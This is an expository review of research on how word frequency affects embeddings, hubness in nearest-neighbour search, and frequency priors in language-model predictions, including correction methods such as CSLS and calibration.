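To be central, common words must be close to many other words, and a direction for frequency does not make them so. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, measured this closeness in static vectors they trained on English Wikipedia with three methods. They sorted the words into groups by frequency and averaged the cosine similarity of 500 random pairs for each combination of groups. With all three methods, the average was highest for pairs of very frequent words.

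To test whether frequent words have similar vectors because they are more alike in meaning, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order and trained new vectors. Each word kept its frequency, but the words around it no longer gave any clue to its meaning. If the vectors reflected only meaning, all combinations of frequency groups would have had the same average similarity. But similarity still depended on frequency, and words with around 10,000 occurrences or more were still highly similar to one another. Some dependence on frequency remained under all 78 combinations of training settings they tried. At least part of the closeness between frequent words is therefore an artefact of how these methods build vectors.

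The artefact can reverse a study's conclusions. To measure gender associations in a text, researchers often take a word's similarity to "she" and subtract its similarity to "he". Valentini and colleagues randomly deleted sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000. The remaining sentences still used "he" in the same ways, but in the GloVe vectors, "war" and "battle" now appeared more female than "hostess".

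In BERT, a Google model from 2018, frequency seems to have the opposite effect. BERT produces contextual vectors, so "carry" gets one vector in a sentence about carrying camping gear and another in a sentence about sound carrying over water. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. Whether or not the meaning was the same, more frequent words had lower cosine similarity between their two vectors, even after the researchers accounted for how many meanings a word has.

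They also counted two uses of a word as having the same meaning if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. Among the 10 percent of pairs with the most frequent words, the experts had found the same meaning in 54 percent, but only 25 percent had a similarity above this cut-off. In a second test, which included pairs of different words, pairs of frequent words also had lower similarities than pairs of rarer words with the same human rating. The effect was modest in that test, where frequency on its own explained 6 percent of the variation between different words.

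This is probably because a common word's vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten sentences from Wikipedia and found the smallest sphere that could hold the word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

Both findings can hold because they concern different vectors. A static method represents every use of "table" with one vector, which includes a frequency component shared with other common words. BERT gives each use its own vector, and for a common word these vectors are scattered. The comparisons also differ, since Valentini and colleagues compared pairs of words with other pairs, while Zhou and colleagues compared cosine similarity with human judgement. Suppose people would rate a common pair at 0.8 and a rare pair at 0.3, and the cosines are 0.6 and 0.3. The common pair has the higher cosine,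 but that cosine still understates how similar people find the two words.

Neither finding establishes the centrality claim. The frequent words in Valentini and colleagues' experiment were close to other frequent words, but most words are rare, and in the GloVe vectors the average similarity between very frequent and rare words was low. Even a high average would not be enough, because a word with a similarity of 0.4 to every other word would appear on none of their lists of ten nearest neighbours if each of those words had ten neighbours at 0.5.

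### From France to Paris in one step

Frequency might also affect how a model connects one concept to another. A model that completes "The capital of France is" runs through many layers of complicated calculation to reach "Paris". For some relations, however, a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

o ≈ W s + b.

Here s is the model's internal vector for the subject (France) partway through the layers, and o is the final internal state from which the model produces the object (Paris). W is a table of numbers and b is a fixed vector. A relation has a linear representation if the same W and b work for nearly all its pairs, so the formula that leads from France to Paris also leads from Japan to Tokyo.

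In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues investigated why only some relations have such a representation. They estimated W and b for each relation from eight examples by calculating how small changes in s would change o. They then tested the formula by using it to change the model's answers. If a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", the formula should show how to alter the vector for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar". The formula's causality score is the share of these edits that work.

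The researchers applied this to 24 factual relations in three models with public training text: OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens of text in the same batches the models received during training. They counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same sequence.

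The average number of these joint appearances correlated at 0.82 with a relation's causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. How often two concepts appear together therefore seems to matter more than how often either appears. For example, if few of the pages that mention a brand also mention its founder, the model might not form a simple link from the brand to the founder, even if the brand name occurs a million times in the training text.

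Causality scores averaged above 0.9 once a relation had about 1,000 joint appearances per pair in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 in GPT-J's and 4,000 in OLMo-1B's. Larger models may need fewer, but three models are too few to tell. The stage of training made little difference, since a version of OLMo saved after only 41 billion tokens was already very likely to have a good formula for any relation whose pairs had appeared together often enough.

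A model can still know facts whose terms appear together far less often than this threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 percent of the time, but the causality score for this relation was only 44 percent. The model must reach many of these answers in a way the formula does not capture.

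These results are correlations. Countries and capitals may have a simple formula partly because the relation is so regular, not only because people write about them so often. Separating these explanations would require changing the counts in the training data and retraining the model, which Merullo and colleagues did not do.

They did show that the link is strong enough to estimate how often an object's name occurs in a model's training text without seeing that text. They fitted a statistical model that predicts this count from how well the linear formula works for the object and from the language model's confidence and accuracy. For relations they left out of the fitting, about 70 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count.

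The method also worked across models. When Merullo and colleagues fitted it on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, 65 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 42 percent when using only the language model's confidence and accuracy and 31 percent when always guessing the average. When they fitted it on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, 49 percent were within a factor of ten, compared with 41 percent when guessing the average.

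Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana's name appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the method estimated 5,826 when it started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry. Its estimates of how often pairs appeared together were also barely better than guessing the average, even though these joint counts had the strongest correlation with causality.

### Whether models process rare tokens differently

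If common concepts have cleaner representations, a model might also have separate mechanisms for them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for such mechanisms using circuits, which are small parts of a model's network of connections that can each do most of a particular task alone. The task was copying. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to predict D. This doesn't require knowing what the words mean, so the researchers could use common or rare words without changing the task.

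They sorted words into four bands by training frequency, matched them for length, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger. Taken alone, this would suggest that the models copy rare and common words differently.

Further tests found no reliable evidence of that. Connections found only in one band's circuit also helped the model copy words from the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Copying also still worked when the researchers exchanged internal states between runs on rare and common words. Even repeated searches within one band produced different circuits, which suggests that the search method picks somewhat arbitrarily among many sets of connections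 that do the same job.

The tests could detect when a model used separate components. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule, and found that the tests detected the difference in those six. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result to the copying task. But the researchers did not look for differences inside individual components, and neither copying nor agreement involves recalling facts about the world. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) also found that models handle rare tokens through changes spread across the network, with no separate module for them.

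### Which concepts get a feature of their own

Researchers often look inside a model's components with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express the model's internal state as the sum of a few directions from a very long list. These directions are called features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, common concepts are much more likely than rare ones to have a feature of their own. Chemical elements almost always have one if they appear often in the training text, but not if they appear rarely. Cities, animals and foods follow the same pattern. As a rule of thumb, a list with N active features has an even chance of including a concept that makes up slightly less than one in N tokens. A list would need roughly a billion active features to have an even chance of including a concept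 that occurs once in a billion tokens.

A model may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but a list of 34 million features, about 12 million of them active, included features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. A model can also specify a concept by combining broader features. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together would pick out New York City.

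The pattern may also come from the autoencoder instead of the model. Claude 3 Sonnet's autoencoders learned from text very similar to its own training text, so a concept that was rare for the model was rare for them too. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple argument for why an autoencoder would favour common concepts. Suppose that a concept is present in a fraction p of a model's internal states. If the concept is not on the list, each occurrence costs the autoencoder an error of 1. If it is on the list, each occurrence costs only a small penalty λ for using an entry. Adding the concept to the list therefore saves, on average,

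p × (1 − λ).

With λ at 0.1, a feature for a concept present in 1 percent of states lowers the loss by 0.009, and one for a concept present in 0.01 percent lowers it by 0.00009. An autoencoder with room for N features minimises its loss by representing the N most common concepts. This assumes that every concept is equally strong in the internal states when it is present. The autoencoder would thus favour common concepts even if the language model encoded rare ones just as well.

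A common concept could take up many entries if it varies along a curve, such as a circle, because the autoencoder can keep reducing its error by assigning separate entries to smaller and smaller stretches of the curve. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single very common concept of this kind took up so many entries that an autoencoder with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. The researchers could not determine whether this happens with real models.

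Other researchers have encountered the shortage of features for rare concepts in practice. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders because standard ones represent rare concepts poorly. In the bird photographs used in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), very few birds had purple underparts, and the autoencoder did not learn a feature for them.

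Frequent concepts seem to be better encoded, at least in the sense that researchers can more easily find a feature or a linear formula for them, but that does not make them central. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a list of one million features has a single feature for San Francisco, and the list of 34 million has eleven narrower ones in its place, which lie close together. These neighbours are all about San Francisco. To be central, San Francisco would have to be close to many concepts that have little to do with the city.

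## Hubs: items that are near neighbours of too many others

Testing the centrality claim requires listing the nearest neighbours of every concept, not just San Francisco's, and counting how many of these lists each concept appears on. If each list has k neighbours, this count is called the k-occurrence of a point x, written Nₖ(x). For example, if "table" is among the ten nearest neighbours of 25 other words, then N₁₀(table) is 25.

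In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) used this count to study a problem that engineers had met separately in speech recognition, fingerprint identification and music search. In each field, a few points, called hubs, appeared on far more lists than the rest. Others, called anti-hubs, appeared on very few or none. The average of Nₖ is always k, so when hubs appear on more lists, other points must appear on fewer.

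The skewness of the counts measures how lopsided they are:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ ((Nₖ(xᵢ) − k) / σ)³,

where σ is the standard deviation of the counts. Cubing gives large deviations much more weight than small ones, so a few very high counts produce a large positive S. Take ten points, with one neighbour on each list. If three points are on two lists, four are on one and three are on none, the counts are symmetric and S is 0. If one point is on six lists, four are on one and five are on none, S is 2.3.

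### Why hubs appear even in random data

Suppose that each point consists of d numbers, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference between two such numbers has a variance of 2, so the squared distance between two points averages 2d, and a typical distance is about √(2d). The squared distance has a standard deviation of √(8d). To convert this into a spread for the distance itself, divide by twice the typical distance:

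√(8d) / (2√(2d)) = 1.

The spread therefore stays at about 1 however many dimensions there are, while the typical distance grows from about 2.4 in 3 dimensions to about 24.5 in 300. In 3 dimensions, some pairs are very close and others are far apart. When Nielsen and colleagues drew 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions, none was below 20. This shrinking of the spread relative to the typical distance is called distance concentration.

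When all distances are nearly equal, being slightly closer to the other points can make a point a near neighbour of many of them, and points near the centre of the data are slightly closer. In d dimensions, a point at distance r from the centre has an average squared distance of r² + d from the other points. In 300 dimensions, r is typically about 17.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A point two standard deviations closer to the centre has an r of 15.9, so its typical distance from other points is √(253 + 300), or 23.5, compared with 24.5 for a point at the typical r.

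A one-unit advantage is large when the distances vary by only about one unit. Among 10,000 points with ten neighbours on each list, a point at the usual distance from the centre would be on about two lists, while the point slightly closer to the centre would be on about 80.

In 3 dimensions, being near the centre helps much less. With 10,000 points, the ten nearest neighbours of a typical point are all within about a quarter of a unit of it. A point in the middle of the data is more than one unit away, so it cannot be one of them. Geometry also limits a point in 3 dimensions to being the single nearest neighbour of at most 11 others. This limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

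Radovanović and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 10,000 normally distributed points and five neighbours on each list. The skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. In 3 dimensions, a point's distance from the centre had almost no correlation with its count, but in 100 dimensions the correlation was −0.87. Across the 50 real data sets they examined, skewness correlated at 0.62 with the number of dimensions and at 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Real data often form clusters, and hubs tended to be near the centre of their own cluster.

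This mechanism does not depend on frequency, since every random point occurs exactly once. A brand that few people have written about could become a hub if its vector lay near the average of the others. The fact that a concept is a hub is therefore not evidence that frequency made it one.

The mechanism requires a centre. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they compared the same normally distributed data by cosine similarity, because the directions from the origin are spread evenly and no point is more central than another. The token vectors of language models are usually spread less evenly. Many share a common direction, forming a cone, so some can be closer to that direction than others.

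### Common words and junk in neighbour lists

Early evidence linking frequency to neighbour lists came from static word vectors. Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, compared six ways of producing such vectors. They found that a simple classifier could often tell common words from rare ones by their vectors alone, even after they had scaled all the vectors to the same length. They had expected common words to be spread evenly through the space, with rare words gathered around related common ones.

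For one of the six methods, called C&W, they also listed the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each word in a standard test of word similarity. Words near the top of these lists tended to be more common than words further down. Cosine similarity apparently reflected frequency as well as meaning, as it did in the experiments with shuffled text.

This finding is consistent with the centrality claim but does not establish it, because an average frequency does not show whether the same common words keep recurring as neighbours. The test words include many everyday ones, such as "money" and "stock", and their neighbours could be common because words of similar frequency lie close together. In that case, a rare word would have rare neighbours. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) describes the finding this way, as a relation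 between a word's own frequency and that of its neighbours, but Schnabel and colleagues had measured the relation between a neighbour's frequency and its place on the list. Counting k-occurrences would have distinguished the two explanations.

In *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014) counted hubs in an experiment on translating English words into Italian. They had 300-dimensional vectors for 200,000 words in each language, and used 5,000 known translations to learn a matrix that converts an English vector into an Italian one. To translate a new word, they converted its vector and looked for the Italian word with the nearest vector.

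They tested this on 1,500 English words, listing the 20 nearest Italian words for each. When they used the vectors of the correct Italian translations, no word appeared on more than 11 lists. When they used the converted English vectors, the largest hub appeared on at least 40 lists.

Most of the biggest hubs were rare junk strings, such as "blockmonthoff" and "04.02.05". The top ten also included the English word "and", which occurs in the Italian text. The nearest Italian neighbour of the English word "backwardness" was the date 11/09/2002. When the researchers added 20,000 more English words, this date was on the near-neighbour lists of 110 of them.

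### Hubs among a model's predictions

When a language model chooses its next token, it compares its internal state with the rows of the unembedding table. Nielsen and colleagues treated this comparison as a kind of distance, defined as

d(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x),

where x is the text so far, y is a possible next token and p is the probability that the model gives it. The nearest neighbours of a text are then its likeliest continuations.

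These distances do not concentrate as distances between random points do. The probabilities of the v tokens in the vocabulary add up to 1, so the average distance is 1 − 1/v in any number of dimensions. The spread of the distances can shrink to zero only if the model comes to give every token the same probability in every context, which a trained model doesn't do. Nielsen and colleagues proved this, so any hubs among the predictions must have another cause.

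They then looked for hubs in five models with between 6.7 and 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three sources: Bookcorpus (books), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) and Pile10k (a small sample of the mixed collection on which Pythia was trained). The passages started at random points in the text. For each passage, the researchers listed the ten most likely next tokens, and they called a token a hub if it appeared on at least 100 lists.

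Every model had around 500 hubs for every source, and the skewness was always above 40. Pythia's 540 hubs for Pile10k were about 1 percent of its vocabulary but filled about 65 percent of the places on the lists. Llama's biggest hub for Bookcorpus, the line break, was among the ten most likely tokens after 19,255 of the 50,000 passages.

These hubs are common tokens. In each case, the rank correlation between the hubs' k-occurrence and their frequency in the source of the passages was at least 0.63. For Pythia on Pile10k it was 0.71. When the researchers used token frequencies from Bookcorpus instead, the correlation for the same hubs fell to 0.25. They concluded that the models adjust their usual candidates to the type of text they are given.

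The gap between 0.71 and 0.25 probably exaggerates this adjustment. Bookcorpus is entirely in lower case, so a token such as "The" never occurs in it, however often Pythia predicts it elsewhere. A comparison with frequencies from a model's whole training text is more informative. For passages from Bookcorpus, Pythia's hubs correlated at 0.72 with frequencies in Bookcorpus and at 0.66 with frequencies in Pythia's training text. For OLMo, the figures were 0.70 and 0.61. The type of text seems to matter, but overall training frequency predicts the hubs almost as well as frequency in Bookcorpus.

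Predictions of hubs were also more often correct than predictions of other tokens, by 5 to 11 percentage points for all five models and all three sources. When Pythia's top prediction for a Pile10k passage was a hub, it was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other tokens.

However, this does not show that favouring common tokens made the models more accurate, because a comma or "of" may be easier to predict than a surname. Nor does a high count show that a model gives common tokens too much probability. "The" is a possible next word in many sentences, so even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities would often have it among the top ten. To find an excess, one would have to compare the probability the model gives to "the" with how often "the" comes next.

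The models acquire this pattern gradually. Nielsen and colleagues examined versions of Pythia saved during training and found hubs after 512 of the 143,000 training steps. For Bookcorpus passages, the correlation with token frequency was 0.39 at that point, 0.62 after 4,000 steps and 0.72 at the end of training.

The prediction hubs can reveal only a limited amount about default concepts because they are mostly not concepts. The top five for each model and source consist almost entirely of "the", "and", "in", "a", commas, full stops and line breaks. A token can be a hub because English grammar constantly requires it, which is not true of the name of a face cream. Counting how often brand names are among a model's candidates would require passages in which a brand name is a plausible next word.

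The cause of these hubs is also unknown. Nielsen and colleagues say they lack a causal account, and their evidence is correlational. The outlier dimensions that raise the scores of very common tokens are an obvious candidate. One could remove these dimensions and see whether the same tokens still fill the lists.

### Hubs among token vectors

Nielsen and colleagues got a very different result from the same models when they compared the rows of the unembedding table with one another. This tests the centrality claim more directly because it shows which tokens are close to many others, although the models do not make this comparison when they generate text.

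Again there were hubs, some of them very large. Measured by ordinary distance, one Llama token was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 others, more than half of the model's vocabulary. The top hubs were nearly all junk. Pythia's were line breaks followed by long runs of spaces, Llama's included strings of block symbols, and OPT's included a marker used only to pad short texts, though OLMo's were recognisable pieces of words, such as "glimp" and "supernat".

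Common tokens were not more central here. Across the five models, the correlation between a hub's k-occurrence and its frequency ranged from −0.45 to 0.05. After the researchers scaled all vectors to the same length, which ranks neighbours exactly as cosine similarity does, it ranged from −0.18 to 0. These correlations are a rough measure because they cover only tokens that were already hubs, many of which never occurred in the texts used for counting. Stronger evidence is that a line break followed by 39 spaces was near the top of the list of hubs, where we would expect "the" if frequency made tokens central.

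The choice of measure also changed the number of hubs. OLMo had 182 by ordinary distance but only two after scaling, which suggests that many of its hubs depended on vector length.

Nielsen and colleagues call hubs like these nuisance hubs, because their closeness to other points has nothing to do with meaning. The distances between token vectors concentrated in Pythia and OPT, as the standard explanation requires. In Llama, Mistral and OLMo, some distances went down to zero, so the hubs in these models remain unexplained. Junk tokens may become hubs because training rarely moves the vector of an almost unused token towards any particular context, which might leave it no closer in meaning to one word than to another. Nielsen and colleagues did not test this.

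For tokens, the evidence is against the centrality claim, at least in the output tables of these five models. This evidence does not cover whole concepts. A brand name of three tokens has no row of its own in the table, and a model combines its parts only in later layers. Nielsen and colleagues compared internal states from the last layer, but these represented whole passages. They found nuisance hubs there too. In Pythia, a fragment about packing boxes in two and three dimensions was a near neighbour of one about a former communication student in Rio and another about an eviction from land that then went to the church.

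### Where hubs do harm

Nuisance hubs matter most in software that answers requests by looking up nearest neighbours. *FM4 Soundpark* describes an early example, a system that recommended songs by their sound on a website where the Austrian radio station FM4 lets musicians upload their music. The site held about 9,000 songs at the time. A hub here is a song that the software rates as similar to very many others, so it keeps recommending that song to listeners. FWF, the Austrian Science Fund, reports that hub songs keep a significant proportion of a collection from being recommended at all.

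A hub song need not be famous, because the software compares recordings. An unknown band's demo could become a hub while a well-known song is never recommended. A listener might mistake this for a bias towards popular music, because the same few songs keep appearing. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the songs were popular before the system began recommending them.

Image collections have hubs too. *GICDM* (2026) measured them in the vectors that several image models produce, by listing each picture's five nearest neighbours. The least affected case was ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with vectors from the model DINOv2. Even there, the top 1 percent of pictures appeared on the lists more than four times as often as average, and a tenth of the pictures appeared on no list at all. Without hubs, the top 1 percent would have appeared slightly more than twice as often as average,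 and fewer than 1 percent of the pictures would have appeared on no list.

People can also make hubs on purpose. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) cites an attack in which one artificial item ranked first for 84 percent of test queries in a system that finds images from text descriptions.

Language models encounter hubs through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The software usually finds these passages by comparing the question's vector with the vectors of stored passages. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that a hub passage can appear in the results for many unrelated questions and dominate the text the model receives. The model might repeat a name from such a passage even if the name was rare in its training text.

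Popular topics can also fill up the results when no single passage is a hub. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) argues that they push niche topics off the short list of passages that the model sees. Suppose a collection has 900 passages about a famous brand and ten about a small one, and a question fits both brands equally well. If the software takes the ten best matches, most or all will probably be about the famous brand, because it has more chances to match well. This effect comes from the topic's frequency in the stored documents and need not involve the model's training data.

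### Correcting for hubs

Most corrections work by making it harder for a point to count as close if it is close to everything. A widely used one is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, developed for finding translations. For an English word with converted vector x and a candidate translation with vector y, the corrected score is

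CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y).

Here r(x) is the average cosine similarity between x and its K nearest neighbours in the other language, and r(y) is the same average for y. Conneau and colleagues set K to 10 and found that 5 or 50 gave essentially the same results. A hub has many close neighbours in the other language, so its r is high, which lowers its score.

Take "backwardness" again, with invented numbers. Suppose its cosine similarity is 0.60 with the date 11/09/2002 and 0.55 with the right translation, "arretratezza". Without a correction, the date wins. Now suppose that the date's ten nearest English words have an average similarity of 0.55 to it, while the average for "arretratezza" is only 0.35, and that r is 0.50 for "backwardness" itself. The corrected scores are then

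date: 2 × 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.55 = 0.15
arretratezza: 2 × 0.55 − 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.25,

and the right translation wins. The term r(x) is the same for both candidates, so it does not affect which one wins. It matters when one compares scores across different English words, for example to choose the most reliable pairs for a dictionary.

In tests where Conneau and colleagues had learned the conversion from known translations, CSLS raised the accuracy of English–Spanish word translation from 77.4 to 81.4 percent. Accuracy rose much more, from 53.5 to 69.5 percent, when the task was to find the English translation of an Italian sentence among 200,000 candidates. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applied CSLS, again with ten neighbours, to vectors from multilingual language models.

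Dinu and colleagues had used a different correction, which reverses the search. It ranks all the English words by their similarity to each Italian word, then picks the Italian word for which "backwardness" ranks highest. The date is close to many English words, so "backwardness" is unlikely to be near the top of the date's ranking. With 5,000 training pairs, the correction raised accuracy from 30.3 to 37.7 percent, and most of the improvement was for words of medium and low frequency. Removing hubs can help rare words even when the hubs are not common words.

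Corrections have also worked for music. *Preventing Hubness in Music Information Retrieval*, from the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), reports that former hub songs no longer crowded the recommendation lists and that listeners could reach the full collections again.

The same treatment would probably make a language model's predictions worse. "The" is a likely next word after many passages, and a correction would lower its score for that reason, even where it belongs. Nielsen and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for hubs when researchers compare a model's vectors with one another, but not correcting the hubs in its predictions.

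## Which answer a model gives when the prompt does not decide

The common tokens that Nielsen and colleagues found among a model's likeliest candidates must get their high scores from somewhere. One source is a constant that each token receives whatever the text says. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found such a constant in GPT-2 and BERT. Just before these models compare their internal state with the table of token vectors, they add a fixed vector b to it, called a bias. If h is the state before this addition, the score of token i is

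(h + b) · u(i) = h · u(i) + b · u(i).

The first term depends on the text so far. The second is constant, so it multiplies the token's odds by the same factor in every context, as a Bayesian prior would. In GPT-2 Small, the second term had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency in the training text.

Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the bias and averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 passages. They compared this average with the word frequencies in the training text using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. Removing the bias raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83 for GPT-2 Small, as common words lost probability and rare ones gained it, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 for the two largest versions of GPT-2. The larger models still predicted words at close to their usual frequencies, so they must store most of the frequency information elsewhere.

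Weakening the bias towards common tokens made the text more varied. Halving it in GPT-2 Large barely reduced the model's ability to predict human writing, but removing it from GPT-2 Small ruined the text. Models with too little bias also tended to write more proper nouns. Even a famous name is rare compared with "the", so the bias makes names in general less likely. It may still favour famous names over obscure ones, but these experiments did not compare names with each other.

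The bias can also change after pretraining. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between its constant and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. The correlation with word frequency in the original training text fell only from 0.78 to 0.73.

Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen have no bias vector at this point, but their outlier dimensions have much the same effect. Macocco and colleagues examined passages after which Pythia-12B predicted "States". The 36 outlier dimensions still added about 5 points to the score of "the", which by itself would multiply its odds by about 150. The model predicted "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions gave it a large enough advantage. In Qwen-14B, switching off 38 outlier dimensions reduced next-token accuracy from 50 to 32 percent, while switching off 38 random dimensions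 made almost no difference.

### Leaning on frequency when unsure

A constant push toward frequent tokens has the most influence when the context provides little evidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports this pattern in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The less certain the model was about the next token, the closer its probabilities were to the token frequencies in its training text.

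Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons in the last layer that help control this. A neuron here is a single number that determines how much of a fixed vector the layer adds to the model's internal state. The researchers set one neuron at a time to its average value and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then repeated the test while preventing any change along the direction that represents token frequency. For some neurons, much of the effect disappeared, so those neurons must work largely through that direction. The researchers called them token frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 Small and a larger Pythia model.

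One of these neurons brings the model's predictions closer to the training frequencies and makes the model less confident. Fixing it at its average value made the model more confident and improved its score on tokens it was already predicting correctly, so the neuron seems to act as a hedge. It lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. The result comes from a single neuron in a small model, but it is evidence that the model overpredicts common tokens, which a count of likely candidates cannot provide.

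The influence of frequency also changes from layer to layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a tuned lens, which translates the internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next token. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time. By the last layer, that share had fallen to about a third, and the model had replaced almost 80 percent of those early predictions.

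A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, so it might itself predict common tokens when an early layer gives it little information. Gupta and colleagues checked the lens and concluded that its readings reflect what the early layers contain. The results fit the fallback claim, at least for single tokens, because the model replaces most of its frequency-based predictions as it processes more of the context.

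### From common tokens to common answers

Researchers noticed that frequency affects whole answers when they began using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to classify texts. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) called this common token bias. They had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 topics, each equally common in the test, and it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often GPT-3 chose a topic correlated at 0.67 with how common the topic's name was in a public word count. This correlation is moderate and based on only 14 names, which also differ in other ways, such as how broad they are.

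The words in the prompt also strongly influenced the answers. When Zhao and colleagues put four solved examples before each factual question, half of the answers from a smaller version of GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers, although only a quarter should have. A model may therefore give an answer too often because of the prompt rather than the training text.

One answer can also have many wordings. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked which North American country has the most people. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.". The rare wording was correct but got a lower probability than a wrong answer because the model divided its probability among all the ways of naming the United States.

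This competition can hide a preference for a famous concept as well as create one. Suppose a model gives a famous company a total probability of 30 percent, split evenly among three names, and an obscure company 15 percent under its only name. A researcher who compared single names would find the obscure company ahead by 15 percent to 10, although the famous company is twice as likely overall.

### Dividing out the prior

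Both groups proposed similar corrections. They measured how likely each answer was after a neutral prompt, which contains no real question, and divided by that:

corrected score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral prompt).

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 had to label film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced the review with "N/A", it still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 percent, which leaves 38.2 percent for "Negative". Now suppose that a real review gets 60 percent for "Positive" and 40 percent for "Negative". The corrected scores are

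Positive: 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97
Negative: 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05,

so the corrected answer is "Negative". The review had made "Positive" slightly less likely than it was with no review at all.

Holtzman and colleagues chose neutral prompts to suit each task. For questions about causes, for example, they measured how likely each answer was after the single word "because". With the largest version of GPT-3, their correction raised accuracy from 33 to 58 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61 to 67 percent on a test of common sense. But it lowered accuracy from 74 to 63 percent on the easier part of ARC, another set of science questions.

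The correction removes the prior even when the prior is useful. In the example of the man who drove to Paris in a pickup truck, the French capital was the better guess by 5 to 1 with the prior included. Dividing the prior out leaves only the evidence from the truck, which favours the town in Texas by 10 to 1. The correction therefore suits tasks in which all the answers should start equally likely, such as choosing among Zhao and colleagues' 14 topics.

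Competition between wordings matters less when the prompt lists the possible answers. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that with a numbered or lettered list and one solved example, every model tested put nearly all its probability on the listed choices. This left little probability for other wordings but did not always improve accuracy.

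Tests on newer models give mixed results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, applied Zhao and colleagues' correction to Qwen3-8B in five tasks, such as rating film reviews on a five-point scale. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. When they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", the model's verdict changed 3.3 percentage points more often with the correction than without it. However, the answers were numerals, so these results are limited evidence about whether the correction would help a rare name against a common one.

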